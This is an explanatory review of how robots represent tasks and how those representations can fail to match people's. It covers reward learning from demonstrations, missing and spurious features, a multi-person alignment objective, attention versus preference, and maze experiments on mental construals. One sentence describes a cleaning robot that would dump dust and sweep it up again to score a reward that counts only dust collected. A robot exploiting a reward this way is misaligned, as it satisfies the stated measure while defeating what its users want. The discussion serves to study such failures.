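# Eliciting how people represent a robot's task, and how those representations differ between people

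## What a robot's task representation is, and why it should match a person's

A robot's task representation is the set of aspects of a situation that the robot takes into account when it does a task or judges how well the task went. People have task representations too. Someone watching a waiter carry soup, for example, attends to the bowl and the child running past, and ignores nearly everything else in the room. When a robot's representation leaves out something a person cares about, or includes something the person doesn't, researchers in human-robot interaction call this representation misalignment. It matters most for robots that learn their goals from people. These robots interpret a person's teaching through their own representation, so if that differs from the person's, they can learn the wrong goal even when the teaching is good.

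A robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee across a table, with a laptop on the table and a person sitting nearby. The arm could take the shortest path. It could also keep the mug level, avoid the laptop, stay low so that a dropped mug does not fall far, or keep its distance from the person. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same scene, and robotics laboratories have run versions of it for years, often with a real arm and cup.

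### Features, weights and rewards

A feature is one measurable aspect in a task representation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for two features that fit the mug. The laptop feature is max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. It equals 0.3 directly above the laptop, 0.1 at a distance of 20 centimetres, and zero from 30 centimetres outwards. The formula omits height because coffee spilled from any height ruins a keyboard. The cup feature amounts to one minus the cosine of the tilt angle, which is zero for an upright cup, about 0.13 at 30 degrees, and 1 for a cup on its side. Features can also encode a fair amount of social judgement. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by the same group, defines a personal-space feature that penalises closeness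 to a person more in front of them than at their side.

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour. Here the score is a weighted sum of the features, and each weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. Someone who worries a lot about the laptop and only a little about delay has a large negative weight on the laptop feature and a small negative weight on path length.

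The person usually cannot state these numbers, so the robot has to learn them another way, most commonly from a demonstration, which is an example of the task that a person performs for the robot to learn from. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had participants guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a high cupboard shelf, over a laptop, to just above a table.

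Such a recording can be used in two standard ways. In imitation learning, the robot copies the person's actions to learn a policy, a rule that maps what its sensors register to what it should do next. This needs no theory of why the person moved as they did, but the robot copies the person's clumsiness along with their skill, and it has little information about what to do in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Once the arm drifts off the demonstrated path, each error puts it somewhere less familiar and the errors compound, as Bobu and Peng (2022) point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. Imitation also assumes that the robot's representation contains the information the person used to choose each movement. If the laptop's position cannot be worked out from that representation, the robot cannot learn to swerve when the laptop is there and go straight when it is not.

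In reward learning, the robot tries to infer the reason for the movement. It treats the demonstration as evidence about the person's reward function, estimates the weights, and plans its own path that scores well. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot with the right features and weights will plan a detour that nobody showed it. The evidence can also come from corrections, such as a push on the arm in mid-movement, or from a person's choice between two recorded paths. The drawback is that the robot needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their rewards, and often a lot of data.

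The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people tend to pick behaviour with a high reward but sometimes slip, and that the probability of a path (a "trajectory", in the technical literature) rises exponentially with its reward:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(weights · features)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Dividing each of these values by their sum over all available paths turns them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two paths across the table, and the person's weights are −2 per metre of path length and −10 on the laptop feature, which is scored at the point where the path comes closest to the laptop.

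| Path | Length (m) | Laptop feature | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.6 − 3.0 = −4.6 | 8% |
| Around the laptop | 1.1 | 0 | −2.2 − 0 = −2.2 | 92% |

The detour's reward is 2.4 higher, which makes it e^2.4, or about 11, times as likely as the direct route, so the person takes it about 92% of the time. To learn from the person's choices, the robot runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose it has the length weight right but does not know whether the person minds about the laptop, so it compares a laptop weight of −10 with a weight of zero. If the weight were zero, the detour would only be a longer route, and the person would take it 35% of the time. A single detour therefore favours the weight of −10 by 92 to 35, or about 2.6 to 1, and three detours favour it by about 17 to 1. The robot can learn this quickly, but only if the laptop feature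 is in its list.

### A missing feature and a spurious one

If the laptop feature is removed, the robot can explain the person's choices only by path length. The person still goes around the laptop 92 times in 100, and the only length weight that reproduces that figure is +8 per metre. The robot therefore wrongly learns that this person prefers longer paths. On an empty table, it will take needlessly long routes. On a table where the longer of two routes crosses the laptop, it will carry the coffee over the laptop. The demonstrations and the arithmetic are correct, so the error comes from the missing feature.

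Bobu and colleagues use a cleaning robot to make a similar point about hand-written rewards. If the reward counts only the dust collected, the best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because nothing in the representation stands for leaving the floor clean. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) also shows the harm from such gaps in simulated robot teaching. Ten simulated people taught an arm to stay near a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. When one or more features were missing, a method that relied on pre-programmed features did worse than the paper's own.

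The robot may be able to detect this gap. If a designer rules out positive length weights as absurd and fixes the weight at −2, the detours look like mistakes. Many versions of the noisily rational model also include a number, β, that multiplies the reward inside the exponential and expresses how closely the person's behaviour follows it. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a high β the person nearly always picks the best one. If path length is the only feature, repeated detours push the estimate of β to zero. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used low estimates of β as a warning, because they suggest that no weighting of the robot's existing features explains what the person did. When distance from the laptop was among those features, a demonstration that kept clear of the laptop gave a high β and the correct weights. In later work by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, the robot asks the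 person to teach it a new feature when β falls below a threshold.

The signal is useful but can mislead in both directions. An inexperienced user who handles the arm badly also produces a low β, and Bobu and Peng identify telling misalignment from noise as an unsolved problem, especially when the robot has to decide after a few observations. The opposite error is probably worse. In the example with a free length weight, +8 per metre explains the detours perfectly, so β stays high and the robot has no reason to ask. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion, and they expect it to become more common as representations become more expressive, because a flexible representation can explain almost any single input. Varied demonstrations expose the error. If the person goes straight across an empty table, for example, that movement is hard to explain with a reward for longer paths.

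A spurious feature causes a different problem. Suppose the robot's list includes distance to a bowl, which the person does not care about, and in every demonstration the bowl stood so close to the laptop that the two distance features always had the same value. A weight of −10 on the laptop then predicts every demonstration exactly as well as −1 on the laptop and −9 on the bowl, so the robot could learn either. If it learns the second and somebody then takes the bowl away, the straight path over the laptop scores −1.9 against −2.2 for the detour, and the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. If somebody takes the laptop away instead, the robot needlessly detours around the bowl.

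Reducing one of these faults tends to worsen the other. A longer list of features is less likely to omit something important, but it gives the robot more opportunities to learn accidental correlations. Robots that learn directly from camera images have the second fault on a large scale, because almost anything in the picture can serve as a feature.

### From hand-written lists to a problem with a name

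For a long time designers wrote the features themselves. Bobu and colleagues cite Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, an early form of reward learning, as one of many examples. A good short list of features lets a robot learn from few demonstrations. But nobody can write down everything that every future user might care about, and the designer usually never meets those users.

With deep learning, a neural network learns what matters from camera images and joint angles, so no one has to write a list. But Bobu and colleagues note that good performance across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task, with no guarantee that the data represent the eventual user. Pre-training on many related tasks reduces that number, but someone still faces a specification problem in choosing those tasks.

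At the time of the survey, there was little evidence about which approach gets closer to people's representations. In one comparison, rewards learned from features that a person taught one at a time had only a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations. This advantage vanished when the taught features were noisy. So structure helps if it is the right structure, which is roughly what we would expect from the mug arithmetic.

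In 2022, Bobu and Peng responded by proposing to split the learning in two: first ask people what matters, with questions or exercises designed for that purpose, and then teach the task. Demonstrations show how to do a task, but they carry information about what matters only indirectly. Andreea Bobu, Andi Peng, Pulkit Agrawal, Julie Shah and Anca Dragan, at Berkeley and MIT, set out the idea more fully in a 2023 preprint that appeared at the main human-robot interaction conference in March 2024. They reviewed over 100 papers on robot representations, found little work that directly addressed whether these match people's, and named representation alignment as a problem in its own right. They also gave it a formal objective, which rewards a small robot representation from which the person's can be easily recovered. They wanted the representation to contain everything relevant to the task, leave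 out what is irrelevant, require little of the person's time and effort, and be explainable.

They offered no practical way of solving the objective. What they left was a list of open challenges:

- Finding kinds of human input that are about the representation itself, such as ranking movements by how strongly they show a feature, describing the feature in words, or looking at it. Exercises that reveal what matters to someone through their behaviour belong here too.
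- Building representations in a form people already understand, such as natural language, so that they can inspect and correct them.
- Getting a robot to detect its own misalignment quickly, before it has learned the wrong task, and without mistaking a clumsy teacher for a missing feature.
- Giving people tools to detect the misalignment themselves. Watching the robot fail rarely tells anyone why it failed, and with a self-driving car nobody wants to wait for the failure.
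- Letting the representation change on both sides. A robot may see a useful tool that the person cannot see, in which case it is the person's representation that needs the addition.

That last item fits awkwardly with the idea of copying a person's representation. Bobu takes it further in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the 2022 paper, by describing alignment as a joint search for a common representation. Most of this work is about one robot and one person. The 2024 paper extends this to several people in an appendix.

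### Robots without a feature list

Much of that work assumed robots that learn one task at a time from a modest amount of data. The leading systems of late 2026 are quite different. On 10 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it moves a hanging cup to a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for the earlier model. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models on Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them with 96% success, although the company did not disclose the number of trials.

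General language models, which were not built for robots, hold the top two places in the Robot Intelligence Index, a ranking of robot-control systems described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). They rank ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes without being given a list of features with weights.

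The designers did have to decide what counted as success, though. In the coffee task, the robot must pour at least 150 millilitres of water through a dripper and spill at most 5%. In the plant-watering task, every pot must get at least 60 millilitres, and the robot may spill up to 20%. The designers evidently think a spill matters more beside a coffee dripper than among flowerpots, which is a sensible judgement about what people care about. The stated rules don't cover how the robot moves the kettle, so a robot that swung it past somebody's face would still pass if it then poured neatly.

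A person's concerns have to enter such a system somewhere, for example through the choice of training data, the wording of the instruction, the success rule or a later correction. Bobu and Peng describe one person who wants coffee as fast as possible, regardless of mess, and another who cares mostly about not spilling it. Both might say "bring me my coffee" in identical kitchens. A robot that gets only the instruction and the view of the kitchen has the same input in both cases. More skill will make it better at whichever version of the task it pursues, but it will still treat the two people alike and serve at least one of them badly.

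A large model has been trained on so much human writing that it can probably guess what most people want, and a good guess will usually be enough. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to a scene almost identical to the mug example, in which an arm carries a fragile coffee cup over a table with a person right beside it. A language model is given eight candidate features, including the cup's tilt and the distances to the laptop, the person, an apple and a fork. It must judge whether "a typical human" would expect that ignoring each feature commonly leads to a clearly undesirable outcome, and answer no if in doubt. This seems a reasonable way to discard the apple and the fork.

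But the question is about a typical human, and the researchers wrote the eight candidates. Someone with an unusual concern, such as a manuscript under the mug's path or a tremor that makes it frightening when a hot mug arrives quickly, gets the typical answer unless they have a way to say otherwise. How much this matters depends on how often and how far people depart from the typical answer, and a robot's success rate on a benchmark doesn't measure either.

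That leaves two difficulties, and progress on one need not help with the other. Even if a robot could learn exactly what each member of a household cares about, it would still have to decide how to act at a table shared by people who might care about different things.

Elicitation is difficult because a robot, or whoever builds it, has to find out which aspects of a task matter to a person who may never have put them into words and has limited patience for questions.

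People care about different things, and the same person cares about different things in different settings. This variation makes it hard to decide what the robot's representation should match, even when people have said what matters to them.

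## The mathematics of matching one person or many

Both difficulties appear in the objective that Bobu and colleagues wrote for the simpler case of one robot and one person. It gives each candidate robot representation a score for alignment, and the best representation is the one with the highest score:

alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖F·R(s) − H(s)‖² − λ · dim(R)

### The objective, term by term

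Here s is a situation, or more precisely a short sequence of world states. R(s) is the robot's list of feature values in that situation, and H(s) is the person's. The robot computes its list from camera images and joint angles, while the person forms theirs from what they see and hear, so the two lists can be based on different evidence about the same situation.

F is a table of fixed numbers that translates the robot's list into a guess at the person's, with each guessed feature a weighted sum of the robot's features. The bars and the square mean taking the difference between the guess and the true value for each feature, squaring it and adding the results. The sum Σ runs over all situations, and "min over F" means that the error is measured using the best translation available. dim(R) is the number of features in the robot's representation, and λ is a penalty per feature that the designer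 sets. With the signs flipped, the robot minimizes its translation error plus λ for every feature.

Three of the four desiderata have a counterpart in the formula. The error term rewards capturing everything relevant, λ penalises irrelevant features, and keeping F to a table of fixed numbers limits how much of the person's time the robot needs. No term covers explainability, but Bobu and colleagues expect it to take little extra work, because a robot with a good translation can show the person example situations labelled with its guesses. They add that people may need language or pictures to make sense of the labels.

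Restricting F to linear maps makes it easier to learn. In principle, the robot could ask the person to label situations with their feature values and fit any kind of function to the answers, such as a neural network, but a network that is reliable in every situation could need a great many labels. A linear map between two robot features and two human ones has only four numbers to learn. Complexity theory has more exact measures of how hard a function is to learn, but Bobu and colleagues use linearity because recent empirical work treats it as a good proxy for low complexity.

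Because the map from the robot's features to the person's must be linear, the objective favours a robot that measures things the way the person does over one that only has enough information to work out the answer. For example, a robot that records its distance d from the laptop, in metres, has all the information in the laptop feature max(0.3 − d, 0), but a linear function of d cannot bend at 30 centimetres. Over seven positions from 0 to 60 centimetres, in steps of 10, the best-fitting line is 0.236 − 0.5d. It leaves a total squared error of 0.019, and the robot needs a constant as a second feature to produce the intercept. A robot that stores max(0.3 − d, 0) itself has no error and needs only one feature.

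### The term nobody observes

The formula treats H as a known target, but nobody observes it. The evidence is what people do and say, and a person may be unable to list the features they use. Asking for labels helps only if somebody already knows which features to ask about.

When Bobu and colleagues applied the objective to data from two earlier studies, they had to supply a "ground truth" H of between one and four features. Their results therefore measure how close a learned representation came to the features the researchers had in mind. Whether the participants had the same features in mind is a separate question. (Researchers can also define alignment through people's judgements of which movements are most alike, which they can at least collect.)

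λ has no natural value either. Bobu and colleagues set it to 0.0001, but the error it trades against depends on the units and on how many situations go into the sum. If H records the laptop feature in centimetres instead of metres, the errors on that feature grow 10,000-fold, although nobody's concerns have changed.

### Ana and Ben

A short appendix to the same paper extends the objective to several people, who may see different things as well as care about different things. It gives three options:

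- Align the robot to a union representation, which contains every feature that any of the people cares about.
- Align it to each person separately, with a personal representation for each.
- Build the union first, then specialise it to each person.

The appendix has no worked example, so this one is constructed here. Ana and Ben both want the mug upright, but Ana wants it far from the laptop and Ben wants it far from people. The example has three situations. In the first, the mug is tilted by 30 degrees over bare table, so the tilt feature is 0.13. In the second, a level mug is directly over the laptop, and the laptop feature is 0.3. In the third, a level mug is directly over somebody's lap, and a person feature with the same formula as the laptop feature is 0.3. All other feature values are zero.

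The union has three features: tilt, laptop and person. Each personal representation has two. The shared core, a further candidate that the appendix does not list, has only tilt, the feature Ana and Ben have in common. Tilt is zero whenever the mug is level, so no multiple of it can reproduce a value of 0.3. The core's error is therefore 0.3² = 0.09 for Ana and the same for Ben. The other representations have no error.

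The penalty is less straightforward because the formula covers one person, and features can sensibly be counted in two ways when there are two people. The penalty can add the number of features the robot uses with Ana to the number it uses with Ben, which counts shared features twice, or it can count each feature the robot stores once.

| Representation | Error | Features in use (Ana + Ben) | Cost by use | Features stored | Cost by storage |
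|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0 | 3 + 3 | 6λ | 3 | 3λ |
| Shared core | 0.18 | 1 + 1 | 0.18 + 2λ | 1 | 0.18 + λ |
| Personal, stored separately | 0 | 2 + 2 | 4λ | 4 | 4λ |
| Union, then specialised | 0 | 2 + 2 | 4λ | 3 | 3λ |

If we count by use, personal representations do better than the union at any positive λ. As λ increases, the shared core overtakes the union at λ = 0.045 and the personal representations at λ = 0.09. If we count by storage, the union does better than separate personal representations, and the core overtakes the personal representations at λ = 0.06 and the union at λ = 0.09. At λ = 0.0001, the core does far worse than every other option under either count, with a loss of about 0.18 compared with less than 0.001 for the others.

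The right count depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the penalty guards against spurious correlations, it should count the features the robot uses, because when Ben teaches the robot, the laptop feature is as spurious as the bowl in the earlier example. If it represents the effort of teaching features, counting stored features is better, since somebody has to teach each feature once. Specialising a union ties for best under both counts until λ reaches 0.09, which is a decent argument for it. But the robot then has to recognise who it is working for and learn which features to switch off, and the formula includes no penalty for either. The formula also doesn't cover the case where Ana and Ben are both at the table.

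The best shared representation also depends on how many people care about each feature. Suppose nine people are like Ana, one is like Ben, and all ten share a single representation, with features counted by use. Adding either the laptop feature or the person feature adds 10λ to the objective, but the laptop feature reduces the error by 0.81 and the person feature by only 0.09. For any λ between 0.009 and 0.081, the best shared representation therefore includes the laptop and omits the person in the robot's way. Ben's concern is surely the more serious one, but the objective compares features without weighting them, so it doesn't account for that. A union of the individual representations avoids this problem because it includes any feature that even one person cares about.

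The choice of situations can also remove a concern from the robot's representation. If Ben always sits right behind the laptop, the laptop and person features always have the same value, and a robot with only tilt and laptop distance reproduces both people's representations perfectly. The penalty then favours dropping the person feature. The sum is defined over all situations, including those where somebody has moved the laptop, but in practice a researcher computes it on a sample.

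### Different weights and different features

Ana and Ben have different features, but they can share a representation that contains the union of those features and differ only in weights. Not caring about a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Ana might have weights of −5 on tilt, −10 on the laptop and 0 on the person, while Ben has −5 on tilt, 0 on the laptop and −10 on the person. With a large enough feature set, differences in features become differences in weights, which ordinary reward learning can handle one person at a time.

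This stops working when a feature is missing from the set. A third user, Cara, wants the mug to arrive with its handle towards her. Suppose two paths match in tilt, laptop distance and distance from people, and differ only in where the handle points. Every set of weights gives them equal rewards, so the noisily rational model predicts that Cara will choose each half the time. If she instead picks the path with the handle towards her nine times in ten, no set of weights can explain her choices.

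It also fails when people use one word for two measurements. Two people say "keep the mug away from the laptop". One fears spills and cares about horizontal distance, since coffee falls, while the other fears that the mug will knock the screen and cares about straight-line distance. When the mug is 40 centimetres directly above the laptop, the laptop feature is 0.3 if it uses horizontal distance and 0 if it uses straight-line distance. When the mug is 20 centimetres to the side at the laptop's own height, both versions give 0.1. With a weight of −10 each, the two people's scores differ by 3 points at the first position and are equal at the second. To imitate the second person using the first person's measurement, a robot would need a weight of 0 at the first position and −10 at the second. If the robot asked whether distance to the laptop mattered, both people would say yes, and it would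 record that they agreed. Weights could cover the difference again if someone noticed that there were two measurements and a designer put both in the set.

People can also differ in how they understand the situation, and a robot can mistake that for a difference in what they want. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. Her simplified version of the city is what psychologists call a construal.

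Rane and colleagues turned this into a grid game with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, some of which had pale notches that a player could walk through. They simulated players who did or did not understand notches and who preferred either goal, and gave two learning programs each player's moves on three grids. In the hard case, the player preferred pink but did not understand notches, and so reached pink only on the one grid where this was possible without a notch. A program that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that the player preferred yellow. A program that inferred the reward and the construal together correctly inferred a preference for pink, because the player had gone there when no notch was needed.

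Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint program and 0.76 with the reward-only one, though each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that every player picks their preferred colour when they think they can get to it. Inferring the preference depends heavily on that assumption, which a robot watching a real household would have to supply itself.

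The paper also bounds how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring construals, but the bound is too loose to help with a case like Alice's. If future rewards shrink by 10% per step and each reward lies between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch between what an action really does and what the person thinks it does. The mismatch ranges from 0 to 2, and it is 2 for someone who thinks an open door is locked. But total reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20, and the bound adds nothing once the mismatch passes about 0.22.

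### Why indifference and inattention look the same

Alice lacked a fact. A person can also know perfectly well where the laptop is, care about it, and still not attend to it while trying to keep a full mug level. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature an attention level as well as a weight. The ordinary noisily rational model has at most one β for the whole reward. Here every feature i has its own attention β_i, which is zero or more, alongside its weight θ_i:

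P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁ · feature₁ + β₂θ₂ · feature₂ + …)

The weight θ measures how much the person cares, and the attention β measures how reliably that concern shows in their movements. Wherever β appears in the formula, it multiplies a θ. Doubling one and halving the other therefore leaves the exponent, and so the probability, of every trajectory unchanged. This means demonstrations can determine at most the product βθ. If β is zero, θ can take any value.

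The two paths from the earlier example, 0.8 metres straight over the laptop and 1.1 metres around it, illustrate this. Everyone gives length the same weight as before, −2 per metre, and attends to it fully.

| Person | Attention to laptop (β) | Weight on laptop (θ) | Product | Takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and worried | 1 | −10 | −10 | 92% |
| Careful, mildly concerned | 1 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
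| Distracted but worried | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | 50% |
| Careful and indifferent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Oblivious but worried | 0 | −10 | 0 | 35% |

More demonstrations do not distinguish the mildly concerned person from the distracted one, because both are equally likely to produce any given record of a thousand trips. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of reward learning applied to travel, the standard learning method adjusts the weights until the model's average feature totals match those in the demonstrations. Both people average 0.95 metres and 0.15 on the laptop feature, so the method gives them the same weights.

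They would want different things from the robot, however. In the last two rows of the table, the robot learns a laptop weight of zero and goes straight across. This is right for the indifferent person, who would lose 0.6 points of reward from a detour, whereas the oblivious but worried person loses 2.4 points when the robot goes straight. If the robot assigns more than a one-in-five chance to the person not having been paying attention, it does better on average by going around. It has to estimate that chance from something other than the demonstrations.

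The same problem arises when one person behaves differently in two places. If the product is −10 at home and −2 at the office, the person may care less about the office laptop or may be more distracted there. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, its feature was zero on every path, and the data do not determine even the product. Moving the laptop would let the data determine the product, but would not separate β from θ.

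Economists are familiar with a milder, harmless version of this ambiguity. They call the noisily rational formula the logit model and use one scale factor for all the weights. As Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*, data determine only the product of that factor and each weight, so analysts usually set the factor to 1. If a person's attention to everything halves, all the learned weights halve and the robot still ranks every path correctly. Uneven attention is a problem because it changes the learned weights relative to one another. The distracted person in the table cares five times as much about a value of 1 on the laptop feature as about a metre of path, but the robot learns that they care equally about both.

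Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into action, and showed that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Ana's detours would then come from a fixed habit and reveal nothing about laptops. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simplicity does not exclude such explanations, which are often simpler than the sensible one. The explanation that a person wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes is about as simple as the sensible one. In the mug formula this would be an attention of −1 and a weight of +10. Merker and colleagues exclude it by requiring β to be at least zero, a reasonable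 assumption that no demonstration could establish. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) makes the related point that attention alone can account for any pattern of choices between options, whatever the preferences. The paper also finds that modest restrictions on how attention works let an analyst rule out many wrong preference orderings, even with limited data.

### The same confusion in surveys and comparisons

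Transport researchers have met this problem with real people. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) analysed a survey in which 368 British rail and bus commuters each made ten choices among three trips. A common type of model allows only two possible weights for each attribute of a trip, zero or one other value, and treats people with a weight of zero as having ignored the attribute. A model of this type estimated that 44% of the commuters ignored the fare. When the non-zero weights were allowed to vary continuously from person to person, the estimate fell to 0% and the model fitted better. In another survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change cut the estimate from 39% to 16%.

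Many people who had seemed to ignore the price evidently cared about it a little. Better statistics can reduce this confusion between small weights and zero weights, but it is harder to find out why a weight is truly zero. In the second survey, the better model still gave 80% of commuters a zero weight for free wi-fi. The literature calls this "non-attendance", but many of these commuters may have read about the wi-fi and had no use for it.

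The same problem arises when people choose between two recorded paths. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models these choices by multiplying the difference in reward between the paths by attention. A robot can learn only this product from the choices, so a near-even split can mean either that the paths are about equally good or that one is much better in a way people rarely notice. Inattention also increases the number of answers the robot needs to tell which path is better. That number grows with one over the square of attention, so the robot needs about 25 times as many answers at an attention of 0.2 as at an attention of 1.

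Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better option in every comparison. Xing gives an example with three items, and similar numbers work for three paths. Suppose paths A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and attention is 0.1 when people compare A with B, 0.5 for B with C and 0.05 for A with C. People then choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 52%. A standard model that gives each path a single score, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B first because B's clear win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

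### What would separate them

To get further, a robot needs other information. If it already knows the weights, it can solve for attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world, where the reward for reaching the goal and the penalties for hitting things were given. From 125 drives each, they could estimate a driver's tendency to overlook traffic cones quite well. The tendency to overlook parked cars was harder to estimate, because the penalty for a crash was so large that the simulated drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their bias. The test was also favourable, since the drivers followed the same model that the researchers used for the inference. This approach doesn't solve the mug problem, where the weights are what the robot has to learn.

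Another approach is to show people one attribute at a time. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves, for two models of choice, that attention and preferences are both identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them, if an analyst can observe choices for any subset of the attributes. The paper notes that online shops collect similar data when customers filter products by size or delivery time. These models rank options on each attribute instead of weighting the attributes, so the result does not carry over directly to the mug example. It is also hard to imagine a demonstration in which only the laptop matters, because the person still has to hold the mug.

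Signals other than the choice can help. In a perceptual task that Xing analysed, answers and response times together gave more information about how far apart two options were than answers alone.

The most direct approach is to change the person's attention and observe the effect. Merker and colleagues have the robot name a feature it is unsure about and ask for more demonstrations. If the distracted person in the table now attends fully to the laptop, their detours rise from 50% to 92%, while the mildly concerned person stays at 50%. The calculation assumes that the request worked, because Merker and colleagues assign a high attention level to the named feature in the new demonstrations instead of estimating it from the data. It also assumes that the request changes only attention. Someone who had never thought about the laptop may start to worry about it because a robot asked, and their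 new detours would look the same as those of a person who had cared all along.

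## Laboratory experiments on how a person simplifies a task

If a robot's question can make someone start worrying about the laptop, the person may have had no settled view of the task beforehand, though elicitation assumes one exists. Psychologists have studied this mostly with mazes, gambles and shopping choices. Their experiments suggest that people build a small representation of a task for each situation, rather than reusing a fixed one, and leave out much of what they can see. But what they leave out is partly predictable, and some of their habits of attention seem to be stable.

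### Which obstacles are worth thinking about

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, treat a construal as something a person chooses. Someone planning a route picks a few objects to think about, plans as if nothing else existed, and then carries out the plan in the real world, where the ignored objects still get in the way. In a living room, a person who thinks about pulling the coffee table but not about the couch behind them will make a tidy plan and then stumble over the couch. The theory is known as value-guided construal, and it scores each construal c by its value of representation (VOR):

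VOR(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of objects in c

U measures how well the plan works in the actual task, ignored objects included. Each object held in mind costs one point.

A small maze, constructed here, shows the trade-off. Every step costs the player a point. The goal is six steps away by an upper route and eight by a lower one. Wall A blocks the upper route, and wall B stands in a corner that neither route goes near. A player who ignores A plans the upper route and pushes against the wall forever. Ho and colleagues discount each later step by 1%, which limits the cost of endless pushing to 100 points. (Over eight steps the discount is small, and the table leaves it out.)

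| Walls in mind | Planned route | Result in the real maze | Cost of thinking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Upper | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | Upper | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A | Lower | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| A and B | Lower | −8 | 2 | −10 |

The best construal contains only A. A player with this construal takes the lower route and never goes near A, but had to think about A to choose that route. An obstacle can therefore matter a great deal to a plan even when it is far from the path. In the theory, the choice of construal is somewhat noisy, and a construal's probability is proportional to e raised to ten times its value. Even so, the one-point gap in value makes "A" about 22,000 times as likely as "A and B".

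In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. When the theory's probability for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.115 in a version where the obstacles vanished at the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route before moving.

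Ratings of one's own past awareness are rather indirect evidence, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. After each maze, they showed 78 people a green and a yellow obstacle and asked which had been in the maze. Some mazes contained obstacles that, like wall A, were relevant but far from the best path. The theory predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the player moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the theory predicted.

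People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or moved past it. Ho and colleagues tested this with two groups who didn't have to plan. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier player's path. Accounting for these groups' answers reduced the theory's coefficient for awareness from 0.175 to 0.054, so a good part of what planners reported probably came from seeing the maze and moving through it. The coefficient for recall accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58. The memory test is therefore better evidence that planning itself shapes what people keep in mind.

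On this theory, a construal depends on both the person and the layout. Without wall A, the same player with the same goal has no reason to think about any wall. Likewise, someone who carries a mug across a table with a laptop in the far corner may never think of the laptop, and would leave it out if a robot then asked what had mattered. They still care about the laptop, and would think of it if it were in the way.

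### Neighbours, habits and practice

People depart in a regular way from the ideal planner that value-guided construal describes. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' data sets and ran a new experiment with 35 people and 24 mazes, each shown in four orientations. They tried to predict a person's awareness of one obstacle from the same person's awareness of the others. In the first data set, the coefficients for the two nearest obstacles were 0.26 and 0.29, and those for the two farthest were both −0.13. So people tend to be aware of an irrelevant obstacle when it stands beside a relevant one. The pattern held after the researchers removed what value-guided construal predicted.

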